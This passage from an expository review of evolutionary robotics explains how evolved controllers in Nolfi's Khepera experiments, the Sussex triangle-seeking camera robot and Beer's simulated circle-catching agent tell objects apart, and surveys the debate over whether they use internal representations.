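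The claim about corners has the least evidence. In 2002, Watson and colleagues suggested that looping might cope better with the walls and with other robots in the way. Lehman and colleagues narrow this to a lower chance of getting stuck in corners, but neither group reports how often robots of either kind got stuck. The built-in random turn also freed stuck robots whatever their controller, so looping could have saved only the time lost before that routine started. Watson and colleagues mention that the evolved controllers also worked well when a robot was alone in the pen, so looping evidently didn't need other robots around to succeed. But they don't report how the swagger controller did alone, so it's unclear whether other robots had held it back.

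## Robots that tell shapes apart by how they move

The light-seeking robots had only one thing to find, but in two experiments from the 1990s, one in Rome and one at Sussex, evolution produced robots that treated two kinds of object differently. They did this without a separate classifier to work out from the sensor readings what an object was. A robot that must approach one kind of object and avoid another seems to need such a classifier, along with a rule that acts on its answer.

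### A cylinder in a walled arena

Nolfi's *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System* describes a Khepera robot in a 60 by 35 cm arena with a cylinder at a random spot. The robot had to find the cylinder and stay close to it. Its fitness was the time it spent near the cylinder, with no term for telling the cylinder from a wall.

The network connected the infrared sensors directly to the two wheel motors, as Nolfi explains in *Evolving Emergent Behaviours*, so the controller was reactive, like the six-number one described earlier. His text gives the network eight sensors and his diagram shows six, so it had either sixteen or twelve connections.

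An observer would probably say that the robot has to explore until it meets something, work out whether that is a wall or the cylinder, and then avoid it or approach it. The second step is hard because, as Nolfi found, the sensor readings that robots get near walls largely overlap with those they get near cylinders. Where the readings are the same, a classifier that uses only the readings from a single moment can't reliably tell the two objects apart, however much it is trained.

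Geometry explains much of the overlap. An infrared sensor measures reflected light, so a nearby cylinder can give the same reading as a wall further off. Comparing neighbouring sensors helps only at close range. Suppose each sensor has a narrow beam and a range of 5 cm, and neighbouring sensors point 45 degrees apart. If a wall is more than about 27 mm from the robot's side, it activates only one sensor, as a small cylinder in the same place would. At closer range, only the wall also activates the neighbouring sensors.

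In every repetition of the experiment, the evolved robots drove forward, turned away from walls and stayed at the cylinder once they met it, rocking back and forth or from left to right. Nolfi sums up their controllers in four rules:

1. Drive forward when the front sensors are inactive.
2. Turn left when the sensors on the right are active.
3. Turn right when the sensors on the left are active.
4. Drive backward when the front sensors are active.

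### Why the robot stays at the cylinder but not at a wall

The robot moves back and forth because it drives forward until the cylinder activates its front sensors, then reverses. After a short retreat, the front readings drop and it drives forward again. The controller updates its commands only every tenth of a second, so the robot can overshoot each time instead of settling at the distance where the two tendencies balance. A robot pushed a few millimetres closer or further away would return to the same rocking motion within a few steps. This makes the rocking a limit cycle in the distance between robot and cylinder, although the network has no rhythm of its own. Nolfi calls the result a behavioural attractor.

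A robot that faced a wall squarely could rock in front of it in the same way, so the difference must come from the turning. According to Nolfi, when the robot turns left beside a cylinder, its sensor readings change so that it next turns right, then left again. Beside a wall, the readings after a left turn make it turn left again, until it no longer faces the wall and drives off.

The four rules don't fully explain this. If a robot turns left on the spot, an object on its right ends up further to the right, whether it is a wall or a cylinder, so a robot that always turned away would lose the cylinder too. The explanation must lie in how strongly the robot responds, which the rules don't specify. Nolfi stresses that the strength of the responses is crucial, because small differences in how sharply the robot turns add up over many steps and can prevent it from staying at the cylinder.

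An invented set of weights shows how such a controller can work. Suppose the robot has four sensors with readings from 0 to 1. FL and FR sit just to the left and right of its nose, and DL and DR point 45 degrees to either side. The wheel speeds are

left wheel speed = 5 − 4·FL − 3·FR − 8·DR

right wheel speed = 5 − 3·FL − 4·FR − 8·DL

| Situation | FL | FR | DL | DR | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement |
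|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing near | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Forward |
| Cylinder straight ahead, very close | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −1.3 | −1.3 | Straight back |
| Cylinder ahead, slightly to the right | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Slowly forward, turning towards the cylinder |
| Wall ahead, slightly to the right | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −2.7 | −0.4 | Back, turning away from the wall |
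| The same wall after the turn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 5 | Forward, still turning away |

The sensors by the nose turn the robot gently towards an object, and the diagonal sensors turn it strongly away. A small cylinder straight ahead activates only the sensors by the nose, so the robot keeps it in front. A wall also activates the diagonal sensors, whose stronger effect turns the robot away.

This controller responds to a difference between the sensor readings from the two objects. The difference appears only when the robot is close to the object and roughly facing it, a position it reaches by driving forward. Ambiguous readings elsewhere don't matter, because the robot does not have to identify the object there.

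Whether this behavior counts as telling the objects apart depends on the description. Nolfi calls it an object categorization skill in one account, but in the other he writes that the robots do not solve the problem by discriminating between the objects. The first description is distal, because an observer can tell which object the robot has met by whether it stays. The second is proximal, because the network has no unit whose activity stands for "cylinder".

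A person who looked only at a dozen connection weights would probably not predict that the robot would rock at the cylinder. Designing such a controller is even harder. Tuci, Massera and Nolfi point out that the designer would have to work out how the robot should move to get useful readings, which they consider extremely difficult.

Designers have sometimes used a robot's movement to tell objects apart, though. Nolfi describes a Khepera robot that Scheier and Pfeifer programmed to turn around pegs. The size of a peg determined how the robot's turning speed changed over time, and it learned from this pattern which pegs to grasp. Mondada and Floreano's ball-collecting Khepera evolved a related solution. When it turned to face an object, the object passed across several neighbouring sensors, which helped it distinguish balls from walls.

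### A camera robot with two shapes to choose from

The Sussex group used vision. In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) ran their experiments on a cylindrical robot, 15 cm across, that hung from an overhead frame. Motors moved it as if it had two wheels. A camera on the robot pointed down at a tilted mirror, which turned to face the robot's direction of travel. A computer tracked the robot's position to score each trial, but the controller received no information about position.

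The equipment reduced each 64 by 64 pixel camera image to three numbers for the controller. Each number was the average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 15, of 25 pixels scattered over a circular patch of the image. The genotype set the position and size of each patch as well as the wiring of the network, so the patches and the controller evolved together.

The network had one input for each patch and one for each of four touch sensors, four output units for the motors, and any number of units in between. Some connections excited the unit they led to, and others vetoed it by cutting its output to zero. The connections could form loops, so this network, unlike the Khepera's, could have internal state.

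Harvey and colleagues evolved the controllers in stages. Two runs from random populations had made little progress after 15 generations. The researchers then watched 30 random controllers, picked one whose behaviour looked interesting and filled the first generation with copies of it. Its descendants evolved first to approach a strip of white paper 150 cm wide, then a target only 22 cm wide. In the last stage, a white paper rectangle 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high hung on a dark wall alongside a white paper isosceles triangle of the same width and height. The robot had to approach the triangle and not the rectangle. This stage took about 15 generations of an hour and a half each, or roughly a day.

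The score was based on the robot's position at 20 moments in each trial. At each moment the robot earned more the closer it was to the triangle, and three times as much once it came within a set distance. It received a penalty within the same distance of the rectangle. The score included nothing about brightness, edges or shapes. Cliff and colleagues had already evolved simulated robots that steered by sight, using a score that did not explicitly require vision.

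The best controller reached the triangle from all four starting positions in the test, including one from which the robot directly faced the rectangle. It also succeeded from many other places near the far wall. Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997) add in *Artificial Evolution* that it still worked when they moved the shapes relative to each other. This rules out the possibility that the robot had simply evolved to drive to a particular part of the wall.

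### How two patches separate a triangle from a rectangle

Harvey and colleagues traced the signals through the evolved network and found that it used only two of the three patches. Their account amounts to this:

| Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | Dark | Turns |
| Bright | Dark | Turns |
| Medium | Medium | Turns |
| Bright | Bright | Turns |
| Dark | Bright | Drives straight |

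The robot therefore turns until patch 2 falls on something white while patch 1 falls on something dark. (In the 1997 paper, Husbands and colleagues simplify this to driving straight whenever the two patches differ.)

To see why this favours the triangle, suppose patch 1 lies directly above patch 2 in the image. As the robot turns, both patches sweep sideways across the wall. The rectangle has vertical edges, so both patches enter and leave the white paper at the same time. Because they are always both dark or both bright, the robot keeps turning. The triangle is wider at the bottom, so the lower patch reaches the white paper while the upper one is still on the dark wall. The robot then stops turning and drives straight.

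This happens only over a small range of headings. Each side of the triangle leans inwards by 10.5 cm over a height of 29.5 cm, or about 0.36 cm per centimetre. If the patches are 10 degrees apart in the image, the lower one is on the triangle and the upper one off it for about 3.6 degrees of turning at each side. The mirror turned in steps of 3.75 degrees, so a robot with its patches much closer together could easily turn past the triangle without stopping.

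The real patches did not separate the shapes as cleanly as in this simplified layout. The robot often fixed on the edge of the rectangle and started towards it. As it got closer, the rectangle filled more of the image until both patches were bright, and the robot turned away towards the triangle. The triangle also grew as the robot approached, and patch 1 became bright there too. But a very small turn made patch 1 dark again while patch 2 stayed bright, as one would expect if patch 1 had slipped off the sloping side, and the robot drove on with only a slight change of direction. The robot thus told the shapes apart during the approach, because a small turn restored the right combination at the triangle but not at the rectangle.

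The rule isn't specific to triangles. The robot would presumably approach any white shape with a similar sloping edge, but the experiment used only two shapes. The experimenters also limited the controller to three brightness values, which made conventional shape recognition almost impossible, so the result doesn't show that evolution would prefer this method given a richer image. The result also comes from one run, whereas Nolfi's robots rocked beside the cylinder in every repetition.

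In the earlier stages, some of the controllers that evolved to approach the small target also relied on other bright features of the room. When Harvey and colleagues started them from new positions or moved the target, they tended to chase spots of reflected light on the walls. The best controller from that stage was much more general and could follow a white cylinder that the experimenters pushed around the arena, although it had evolved only with a fixed target. But it also relied on a software error, which had disabled the touch sensors and turned one of their inputs into a source of random noise. The network used this noise in the circuit that made the robot turn while it searched for the target, so fixing the error might have made the robot perform worse.

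### Do these robots represent the shapes?

In *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines*, Cliff and Noble (1997) used the triangle robot and six other projects to question the assumption, common in machine vision work at the time, that a seeing machine builds an internal model of the scene and acts on it. They write that, as far as they know, nobody had found such a model in any of these evolved machines, although an engineer could easily have designed one for each task. Their examples include the Khepera in the corridor and Beer's simulated agents that distinguish shapes, but not the homing Khepera, for which Floreano and Mondada had claimed an internal map. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception* later analysed one of Beer's agents, which catches circles and avoids diamonds.

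Cliff and Noble themselves point out that most of the researchers who built these machines doubted that representation was a useful idea, and so may have had an interest in not finding any. Cliff, who helped build the triangle robot, was one of them. He and Noble therefore ask for a definition that would let an independent person check whether a machine uses representations. They suggest that a representation, unlike a correlation, must be able to be wrong. In their view, nothing in these robots meets that condition, because the signals stand for outside objects only to a human observer.

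The robots that chased reflected light are a difficult case for this argument because they seem to have mistaken the reflections for the target. Cliff and Noble could reply that this is a mistake only to someone who knows what the experimenters wanted. But the controllers evolved because their responses to brightness had led earlier robots to the target, which is some reason to say the signal was supposed to indicate the target. The dispute is partly about the word "representation". It is clearer from the wiring that neither the Khepera nor the triangle robot builds a model of an object's shape before it acts.

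### Modules that match no named behaviour

Nolfi's object-clearing Khepera, whose training the first section described, had a harder version of the wall-and-cylinder problem. The arena was the same size but contained five cylinders, each 2.3 cm across. When its gripper was empty, the robot had to approach cylinders and avoid walls. When it was carrying a cylinder, it had to approach a wall, drop the cylinder on the other side and avoid the remaining cylinders. When the robot faced a cylinder, only one of the seven sensor readings indicated whether to approach or avoid it. That reading came from a light barrier that detected whether the gripper held anything. Nolfi expected a network to handle this better if different parts of it could take control in different situations.

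Nolfi compared five networks in simulation and on the real robot. Three had no modules. Of these, one connected sensors directly to motors, one had hidden units and one had feedback connections. In the fourth, Nolfi had divided the work himself between two modules, one that controlled the robot while the gripper was empty and another that controlled it while the gripper was full.

In the fifth network, evolution determined how control was divided among modules. The network had 128 adjustable numbers and four outputs, which controlled the left wheel, the right wheel, picking up and releasing. Two modules competed for each output. Each module produced a motor command and a number that served as its bid, and at each step the module with the higher bid controlled the output. Because each output switched separately, the network could use 16 combinations of modules. Evolution could also leave some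 modules unused.

In the network that did best, control passed from one module to another according to particular combinations of sensor readings and motor responses. The modules therefore did not match the behaviours an observer might name, such as exploring, lining up with a cylinder, picking it up, carrying it to a wall, lining up with the wall and releasing it. One of these behaviours could involve several modules, and one module could contribute to several behaviours.

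Nolfi concludes that designers may have serious trouble dividing a complex task into suitable modules in advance. His comparison offers only limited support for this, because it included just one division made by hand. He calls that division arbitrary, though he considered it the most reasonable one. A different division, or one with as many modules as the evolved network had, might have done better. The mismatch between modules and named behaviours is stronger evidence, because the network performed well without the divisions an observer would expect.

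### When current readings are not enough

The cylinder robot shows how much a controller can do without memory. In *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents* (2002), Nolfi argues that such controllers can solve relatively complex tasks, but he places them at one end of a range. Agents that rely entirely on internal representations are at the other end, and many agents in between keep some trace of what they have recently done.

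Ambiguous readings cause a reactive controller no trouble at the cylinder, because the robot's movements soon produce readings that lead to different behaviour for the two objects. But if the right response depends on something that is no longer there, moving may not help. (Sometimes a robot can store the information in its position instead, as later experiments show.)

Nolfi describes a task of this kind from his work with Gigliotta. A small wheeled robot followed the walls of a 52 by 60 cm maze with a lamp in the central corridor. A black disk lay somewhere on the floor for a limited time. After the disk was gone, the robot had to switch on a signal each time it returned to that place. It could not determine where the disk had been from its current sensor readings, and different stretches of wall could produce much the same readings.

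The evolved controller had two internal neurons whose activity changed slowly. Each type of sensory situation, such as a wall on the right or a light ahead, pushed the neurons towards a particular resting state. The situation always changed before they reached it, so their activity still depended on what the robot had sensed earlier, for how long and in what order.

Suppose the robot enters two identical corridors, one after passing the lamp and the other after passing a corner. One neuron's activity starts at 0.2 in the first corridor and 0.8 in the second, and in both it moves towards 0.5 with a time constant of 20 seconds. After ten seconds, the activity is about 0.32 in the first corridor and 0.68 in the second, although the sensor readings have been the same in both. The robot can therefore respond differently in the two corridors, which no reactive controller could do from those readings.

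The real robot took a little over a minute to drive each lap of the maze, and as it drove, the activity of its two neurons settled into a limit cycle. Different points on the cycle corresponded to different places in the maze. Nolfi calls this a spatial representation, but it depends on how the robot moves. If the robot drove much more slowly, the neurons would have more time to approach each resting state, and the same place would produce different activity. Evolution had adjusted the robot's route and speed together with the time constants of its neurons.

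## The simulated agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

Nolfi's robot in the maze needed slow neurons because the black disk was gone by the time the robot had to respond. Beer's simulated agent usually has its object in view, yet its evolved network also relies on activity that persists over time. Beer spent 35 pages analysing this agent, from its behaviour down to individual connections between neurons. He explained how the agent achieved a nearly perfect score and found several mistakes it made that the score did not reflect.

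Beer used a simulation because no experiment could yet study an animal's nervous system, body and surroundings at once. In *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*, Beer (2002) compares such agents to the frictionless planes of physics, which leave out most of the real world to make the basic principles easier to see.

### The agent, the objects and the score

The agent is a disc 30 units across that slides left and right along the floor. An object falls straight down at 3 units per unit of time, from a starting point up to 50 units to either side. The object is either a circle 30 units across or a diamond, which is a square with 30-unit sides standing on one corner. The agent has seven distance sensors, whose rays fan out upwards over 30 degrees. When the object crosses a ray, that sensor's input grows as the object gets closer.

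The controller is a CTRNN with 14 neurons. Seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which all connect to one another and drive two motor neurons. The left and right halves of the network are mirror images. If x is the object's horizontal position relative to the agent, and o₁₃ and o₁₄ are the outputs of the motor neurons, each between 0 and 1, then

dx/dt = 5(o₁₃ − o₁₄)

The agent therefore moves only when its two motor neurons differ, and its top speed is 5.

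The fitness function averages the results of 24 trials, whose starting positions cover the range evenly. Each trial scores

p = 1 − |d| for a circle

p = |d| for a diamond

where d is the horizontal distance between the centres of object and agent when the object reaches the agent's level. (Beer reports scores as percentages, so he must have scaled d to run from 0 to 1.) The agent's path before that moment doesn't count.

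Beer ran the search 14 times with minor variations, and seven runs produced agents that scored above 90 per cent. He analysed the best one, which had reached 99.83 per cent on the 24 trials after 80 generations. On 10,000 drops from random positions it scored 97.08 per cent.

Most of the difference came from circles. For two ranges of starting positions, one on each side of the centre, the agent moved away from the circle instead of catching it. Both ranges lay between the positions used in the 24 trials, so these failures did not lower the agent's fitness during evolution. Circles that start very close to the centre follow the path typical of circles from the opposite side, and the failures occur where the agent's response changes from one pattern to the other.

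Beer's design caused another failure. A diamond that falls from exactly overhead gives the left and right sensors equal readings. Because the network is symmetrical, both motor neurons respond equally, so the agent stays where it is and catches the diamond.

### How it scans a falling object

The agent first moves underneath the object, whatever its shape, and scans it by moving back and forth. If the object is a circle, these scans get narrower until the agent stops directly underneath. If it is a diamond, the agent starts in much the same way, though a little faster. But at the second point where it would turn back towards a circle, it pauses and then moves further away. Beer suggests that scanning makes the small differences between the two objects easier to detect with only seven rays.

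He also held objects still at different heights. The agent centred itself under anything 175 or 200 units above it. At heights between 100 and 150 it kept scanning, faster for a diamond than for a circle. At 75 it stayed under the circle and avoided the diamond, as in a normal trial. At 50 it instead avoided the circle and centred itself under the diamond.

The reversal at 50 does no harm in normal trials, because the agent has already centred the circle or moved away from the diamond by then. But it means the network has no fixed response to circles. The agent catches them only because they fall and so trigger its responses at different heights in the usual order.

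### Width and shape

The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the two differ only at the diamond's four corners, and the agent can detect at most three. Beer tested all eight combinations of these three corners being present or absent. The agent avoided any object with a left or right corner, while the corner pointing down at it made very little difference. This suggested that the agent was responding to width.

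Beer then varied the width of lines, wedges, ellipses and diamonds. For all of them, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a similar width, on average 33.1 units, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between kinds of object. This boundary lies between the widths of the circle (30) and the diamond (30√2, or about 42.4). It moved slightly with the kind of object, so how far an object sticks out towards the agent also had a small effect.

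The fitness function could not distinguish a response to width from a response to shape:

| Object | Width | If the agent responds to shape | If the agent responds to width | Present during evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 30 | Catches it | Catches it | Yes |
| Diamond | 42.4 | Avoids it | Avoids it | Yes |
| Wide circle | 42.4 | Catches it | Avoids it | No |
| Narrow diamond | 30 | Avoids it | Catches it | No |

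Every circle in the trials was narrow and every diamond was wide, so two agents that used different cues could get identical scores. The boundary between catching and avoiding could also fall at any width between the circle's 30 and the diamond's 42.4 without affecting the score. In this agent, it is only a quarter of the way from the circle's width to the diamond's.

It is less clear whether Beer wanted the agent to respond to shape. For *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, an undated MIT course paper, Fitzpatrick evolved his own agents from Beer's 1996 description, which came before the full analysis. According to Fitzpatrick, Beer had speculated that the agent distinguished smooth objects from pointed ones. Fitzpatrick calls width a "hack" and doubts that Beer meant to make it available to the agent.

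All of Fitzpatrick's agents used width too. The one he analysed treated a circle 42.4 wide as a diamond and a diamond 30 wide as a circle. He had limited success when he tried to evolve agents with circles and diamonds of equal width. The best agent moved to a set distance from the object by a set time, then drifted closer or further away depending on small differences in its sensor readings, but it was not very reliable. He thought objects of many sizes would work better, but the search became too hard for his method and computing resources. Width was evidently the easier cue, although these few attempts don't show how hard it is to evolve a response to shape.

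### Why the agent overshoots

To find out how the network produced the scans, Beer calculated how the agent would move if the object stayed at one point indefinitely. With constant input, the network always settles to a steady state, which gives a steady sideways velocity. He repeated the calculation for every object position to produce a map, which he calls a steady-state velocity field. When the object is in some regions of the map, the agent moves to centre it, and when it is in others, the agent moves away. When the object is in a region directly above the agent, the agent stands still.

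In a real trial the object and the agent both keep moving, so the network never catches up with the map. When the agent passes under the object, the velocity on the map reverses, but the neurons take time to respond and the agent continues past the centre. Beer calls this lag "neuronal inertia".

A much simpler system than Beer's shows the effect:

dx/dt = v

τ dv/dt = −kx − v

Here v is the object's sideways velocity relative to the agent, and −kx is the velocity on the map, which always points towards the centre. The constant k sets how strongly the agent responds to an object off to one side, and τ is the response time. If τ is close to zero, v equals −kx and the agent centres the object without overshooting. If kτ is greater than 1/4, it overshoots and swings back and forth. With kτ = 4, each swing goes about 44 per cent as far as the one before.

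The evolved agent's scanning depends on such a lag. When Beer shortened the time constants of the interneurons, the agent became much worse at telling circles from diamonds. This agent therefore needs internal state, unlike Nolfi's robot at the cylinder. Its scans come from a delayed response to an object whose position keeps changing, so the network doesn't need to generate a rhythm internally.

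A catch ends in the region where the agent stands still. When an object covers the middle five rays or all seven, the sensory neurons inhibit the interneurons more than they excite them. The interneurons then fall silent, and nothing makes the outputs of the two motor neurons differ. The agent's scans are already narrowing when a circle enters this region, so the remaining inertia isn't enough to carry the agent out again.

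A wider object covers the same rays from further away. By Beer's formula for diamonds, the region begins at a height of m·w/2, where w is the object's width and m is the slope of the sixth ray. If the rays are evenly spaced, m is about 5.7, so the region begins at about 85 units for an object 30 wide and 120 for one 42.4 wide. The avoidance regions around that region also extend higher as the object widens. With the usual diamond, they push the agent to one side before it can settle underneath.

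### Why it catches some wider diamonds

Beer plotted the object's position relative to the agent together with the output of one interneuron, putting many trials on the same plot. The trajectories formed two bundles, one for objects that started on the left and one for those that started on the right. The bundles wound around each other, crossing at the midline as the agent scanned. For circles, they crossed three times and merged when they met a fourth time, because the agent had come to rest under the object.

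As the object gets wider, the avoidance regions push the bundles apart earlier, so the bundles no longer cross a fourth time. This produces the boundary at a width of about 33. But the standing-still region is also growing upwards. At a somewhat greater width it reaches the bundles' third crossing, and the agent can come to rest there instead. The agent therefore catches some objects that are nearly as wide as the diamond it reliably avoids.

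Beer had found these catches before he could explain them. He had tested shapes that blended the circle and the diamond, using a number α that ran from 0 for the circle to 1 for the diamond. Catching fell off at about α = 0.3, as expected, but rose again around 0.85. A blend is about 30 + 12.4α units wide, so those values correspond to widths of 33.7 and 40.5, close to the averages of 33.1 and 40.3 from the tests with various objects. (He also noted a faint peak near α = 0.6, which the crossings don't explain.)

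This account led to a prediction. If the agent caught near-diamonds where the bundles crossed for the third time, it should catch still wider ones at the two earlier crossings. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both further peaks:

| Width of diamond | Agent's response | Where the bundles merge |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to about 33 | Usually catches it | Fourth meeting |
| Around 40 | Often catches it | Third |
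| 42.4, the width used in evolution | Nearly always avoids it | They separate |
| About 47.7 to 54.5 | Sometimes catches it | Second |
| From about 59 upwards | Catches it increasingly often | First |

Beer also calculated where each peak should begin. For a diamond 30 wide, the bundles meet about 13.6 units below the top of the standing-still region. He calculated the diamond width that would put each earlier crossing the same distance below the top, and these widths matched the tests fairly well. Once a diamond is wide enough, the region near the agent becomes too large for any trajectory to escape.

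These tests are stronger evidence than an explanation of the original behaviour alone, because they could easily have failed. They also show that "avoids wide objects" is only roughly true of the agent. It catches diamonds in two ranges of width, one below and one above the width of the diamond it evolved to avoid. Selection had acted on its behaviour at widths of 30 and 42.4, while its responses to other widths followed from how the bundles happened to wind.

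### Tests on single neurons and connections

Beer traced the catch to particular neurons. Interneuron 9 is active when the agent scans from left to right. Sensory neurons normally inhibit it towards the end of the scan. But during the final scan before a catch, interneuron 12 also becomes active and stops interneuron 9 early.

If this early stop kept the agent under the circle, cutting the connection from interneuron 12 to interneuron 9 should make the agent overshoot. Beer cut the connection just as the circle entered the standing-still region. As he had predicted, interneuron 9 stayed active for longer, and the agent passed under the circle and then moved away. The movement looked much like the agent's usual response to a diamond, but came one scan later.

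Beer also removed interneuron 10, which is inactive most of the time. Performance on diamonds barely changed, from 99.38 to 99.18 per cent, but performance on circles fell from 95.08 to 88.77 per cent. He attributes the drop to a small contribution from the neuron at one crucial point. Its average activity would therefore have been a poor guide to its importance. Removing the neuron permanently could not show when it mattered, whereas the brief cut between neurons 12 and 9 tested both the connection and its timing.

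Fitzpatrick's agent used width differently. When an object fell on its right, only two of its seven sensors helped significantly to distinguish the shapes: the rightmost one and the one just left of centre. These two sensors' active periods overlapped as the agent moved under a diamond, but were separated by a gap when the object was a circle.

Fitzpatrick identified the two sensors by feeding one sensor at a time the readings for the opposite shape while the other six detected the real object. When he artificially varied the length of the gap, the agent's response changed gradually from full approach to full avoidance. When he replaced the distance readings with on/off signals, the agent still told the objects apart and became only a little less efficient at catching. It also avoided objects narrower than about 20 units. Two agents with the same body plan and task could therefore both use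 width but respond differently to widths that the trials did not include.

### Changing the object during the fall

Beer switched one shape for the other at different moments during the fall to test when the agent decides whether an object is a circle or a diamond. If the agent made a single decision, only switches before that decision should change the outcome.

The outcome alternated several times as the switch in shape came later. If a circle became a diamond while the agent was first centring it, the agent responded to the new shape. If the switch came during the first scan, the agent mostly went on to catch the object. During later scans, a switch could change the outcome again, except around the moments when the agent reversed direction. The agent was not largely committed to catching until the final reversal. The pattern was less clear when the object started as a diamond, but the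 agent was fairly committed to avoiding it by the time it paused.

This is because switching the object replaces one velocity field with another while the agent is already moving. The new field can lead to either outcome, depending on the object's position and the state of the neurons at that moment. Beer concludes that the decision is spread over most of the trial, and that it makes little sense to place it before the movement that expresses it.

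Fitzpatrick found a simpler pattern. His agent responded to the new shape only if the switch came early enough, even though it could still detect the object afterwards. He also slightly disturbed individual interneurons at different times. Three of the five were insensitive to this. Disturbing either of the other two could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle, but only during a limited period that roughly matched the one in the switching test. It is therefore reasonable to say that this agent made its choice within a particular period. The repeated changes of commitment in Beer's agent are a feature of one evolved solution, not a requirement of the task.

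In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action* (2003), a commentary on Beer's paper, the philosopher Andy Clark objects to Beer's definition of a decision. Beer considers a decision made only when the agent can no longer change its response. Clark points out that people often make a firm decision and later change it, even without new information.

The objection is sound in that sensitivity to a switch doesn't prove there was no earlier decision. An agent that had identified a circle and then noticed that it had become a diamond would also change course. But an agent that simply updated its decision should respond to any switch that left it enough time to move. Beer's agent ignored some early switches and responded to later ones, which fits his account better.

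### The dispute over representation

Beer found no neuron that detected circles or corners, and no sign that any combination of interneurons represented width, although the agent's behaviour depended on width. The same interneurons became active several times in trials with either object. He argues that their activity matters because it changes how the agent moves and responds to later input. In his view, the test on neurons 12 and 9 shows that the connection between them affects behaviour, but not that either neuron represents anything.

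Beer also argues more generally that if "representation" means any internal state that correlates with something outside, the claim that minds use representations explains very little, because physical systems in general have internal state. He accepts the term for internal states that one can reliably identify as standing for the agent's goals or surroundings, but he found none in this agent.

He grants that the task may be too easy to settle the matter. Because the object is there to sense, the agent has little need for an internal stand-in. In *May We Have Your Attention*, Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer later examined a harder task, in which an agent has to attend to one object among others. They began with the demands of the task because they thought those had to be clear before the agents could be analyzed in detail.

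A systematic search might still have found a combination of neurons in Beer's agent from which one could read the object's width, but Fitzpatrick's results suggest that this would prove little. In his agent, the activity of every interneuron correlated with width, which is unsurprising because every sensor feeds every interneuron and the interneurons feed one another. The two neurons sensitive to kicks are better candidates because their activity both correlated with the object and affected the outcome.

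Fitzpatrick still prefers not to call this a representation, because the relation between neurons and object held only briefly, its timing depended on the object's distance, and a different pair of neurons took over when the object fell on the other side. He describes the moment as a bifurcation, a point at which a small difference sends the system towards one of two outcomes. The switch between pairs of neurons is his weakest reason, because he had forced the two halves of the network to be mirror images.

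He also mentions, in a footnote, another agent in which one neuron had high activity for diamonds and low activity for circles. Most people would probably call that a diamond detector. Fitzpatrick, like Cliff and Noble, answers that the neuron's activity may be a label only to an observer. Even so, this agent limits what one can conclude from Beer's, because evolution can produce a network with or without such a neuron, and the score doesn't depend on which it produces.

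Clark doubts that Beer's approach would work for more complicated minds. He imagines a child playing the same task as a video game. She may move the wrong way and know at once that it is a mistake, yet be unable to correct it. Because her judgement and her action conflict, Clark thinks an explanation should treat them separately, perhaps by saying that she represents the goal while something else controls her hand. Beer's agent can't have this experience, because the same few neurons do everything and its movement is the only evidence of any judgement.

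Clark admits that he may seem to be changing the criteria. His example shows why the lack of a representation in this agent is weak evidence about people, who can report what they think an object is without acting on it. It doesn't show that Beer overlooked a representation in the agent.

In another commentary, *Mind/body problems?*, de Pinedo and Noble accept that the agent contains no detectors but defend ordinary descriptions of what it does. They doubt that anyone given only the equations could work out that the system's purpose was to catch circles and avoid diamonds. They would keep words such as "knowledge" and "meaning", but use them to describe the agent and its surroundings together, not something inside the network.

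They are right that Beer needed the ordinary description to begin his analysis. But that description can also mislead. The width tests show that "catches circles" is accurate for the circles in the 24 trials but wrong for wide ones. The equations allowed Beer to predict where the description would fail.

The philosopher Zednik (2011) uses the agent to challenge the view that dynamical explanations work by deriving behaviour from general laws. Beer's analysis supports him, since much of it traces the behaviour to particular parts and connections. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that models like Beer's can correct mistaken assumptions about which behaviours need internal representations. The catching agent suits this more modest purpose, because one working case is enough to show that a task doesn't require a detector.

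Other researchers have applied information theory, which measures how much one signal reveals about another. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) gave agents a modified version of the task in which blocks drifted sideways as they fell. The agents had four sensors, and three of the eight possible combinations of readings could come from more than one kind of block. An agent also had to work out the direction of drift, which no single set of readings can show. In this version, internal state therefore has a use beyond delaying a response.

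Beer later described information theory and dynamical systems theory as two mathematical lenses on the same system in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*. On this view, the question is what each theory explains and how the explanations relate, not which theory is correct. For example, an information measure could show that a neuron's activity carries information about width, while the velocity field shows how that activity changes the agent's path.

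Beer had analysed only one agent in full and left open how far his results applied to others. *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters* (2017) examined a similar task in many evolved agents, which caught circles and avoided lines and whose neurons communicated in brief pulses. The analysis used transfer entropy, which measures how much one neuron's past activity improves predictions of another's beyond what the second neuron's own past provides. These measurements yield an "effective network" of the influences between neurons during a task, which may differ from the network of physical connections. The effective networks clustered by whether the agent was catching or avoiding, even though each agent used the same wiring for both.

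## Memory and learning tasks solved without the expected memory or learning

To study memory, experimenters remove the cue before the robot has to respond, as in Nolfi's maze with the black disk. In the road sign task, a robot starts at the bottom of a T-shaped maze and passes a light on the left or right of the corridor. At the junction, with the light now behind it, the robot has to turn towards the side where the light was. A robot that does this reliably seems to have remembered the light.

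A robot that turns the correct way after passing a light may have only driven to one side of the corridor, without remembering the light. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, credit Ziemke and Thieme with showing that a reactive robot can solve this task by approaching the light while it is visible and then following the nearby wall, which leads it around the correct corner.

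A simple model shows how position can carry the information. Suppose the corridor is 100 cm wide, y is the robot's distance in centimetres to the right of the midline, and the robot steers to stay 20 cm from whichever wall is nearer. Then

dy/dt = −k(y − 30) when y is above 0

dy/dt = −k(y + 30) when y is below 0

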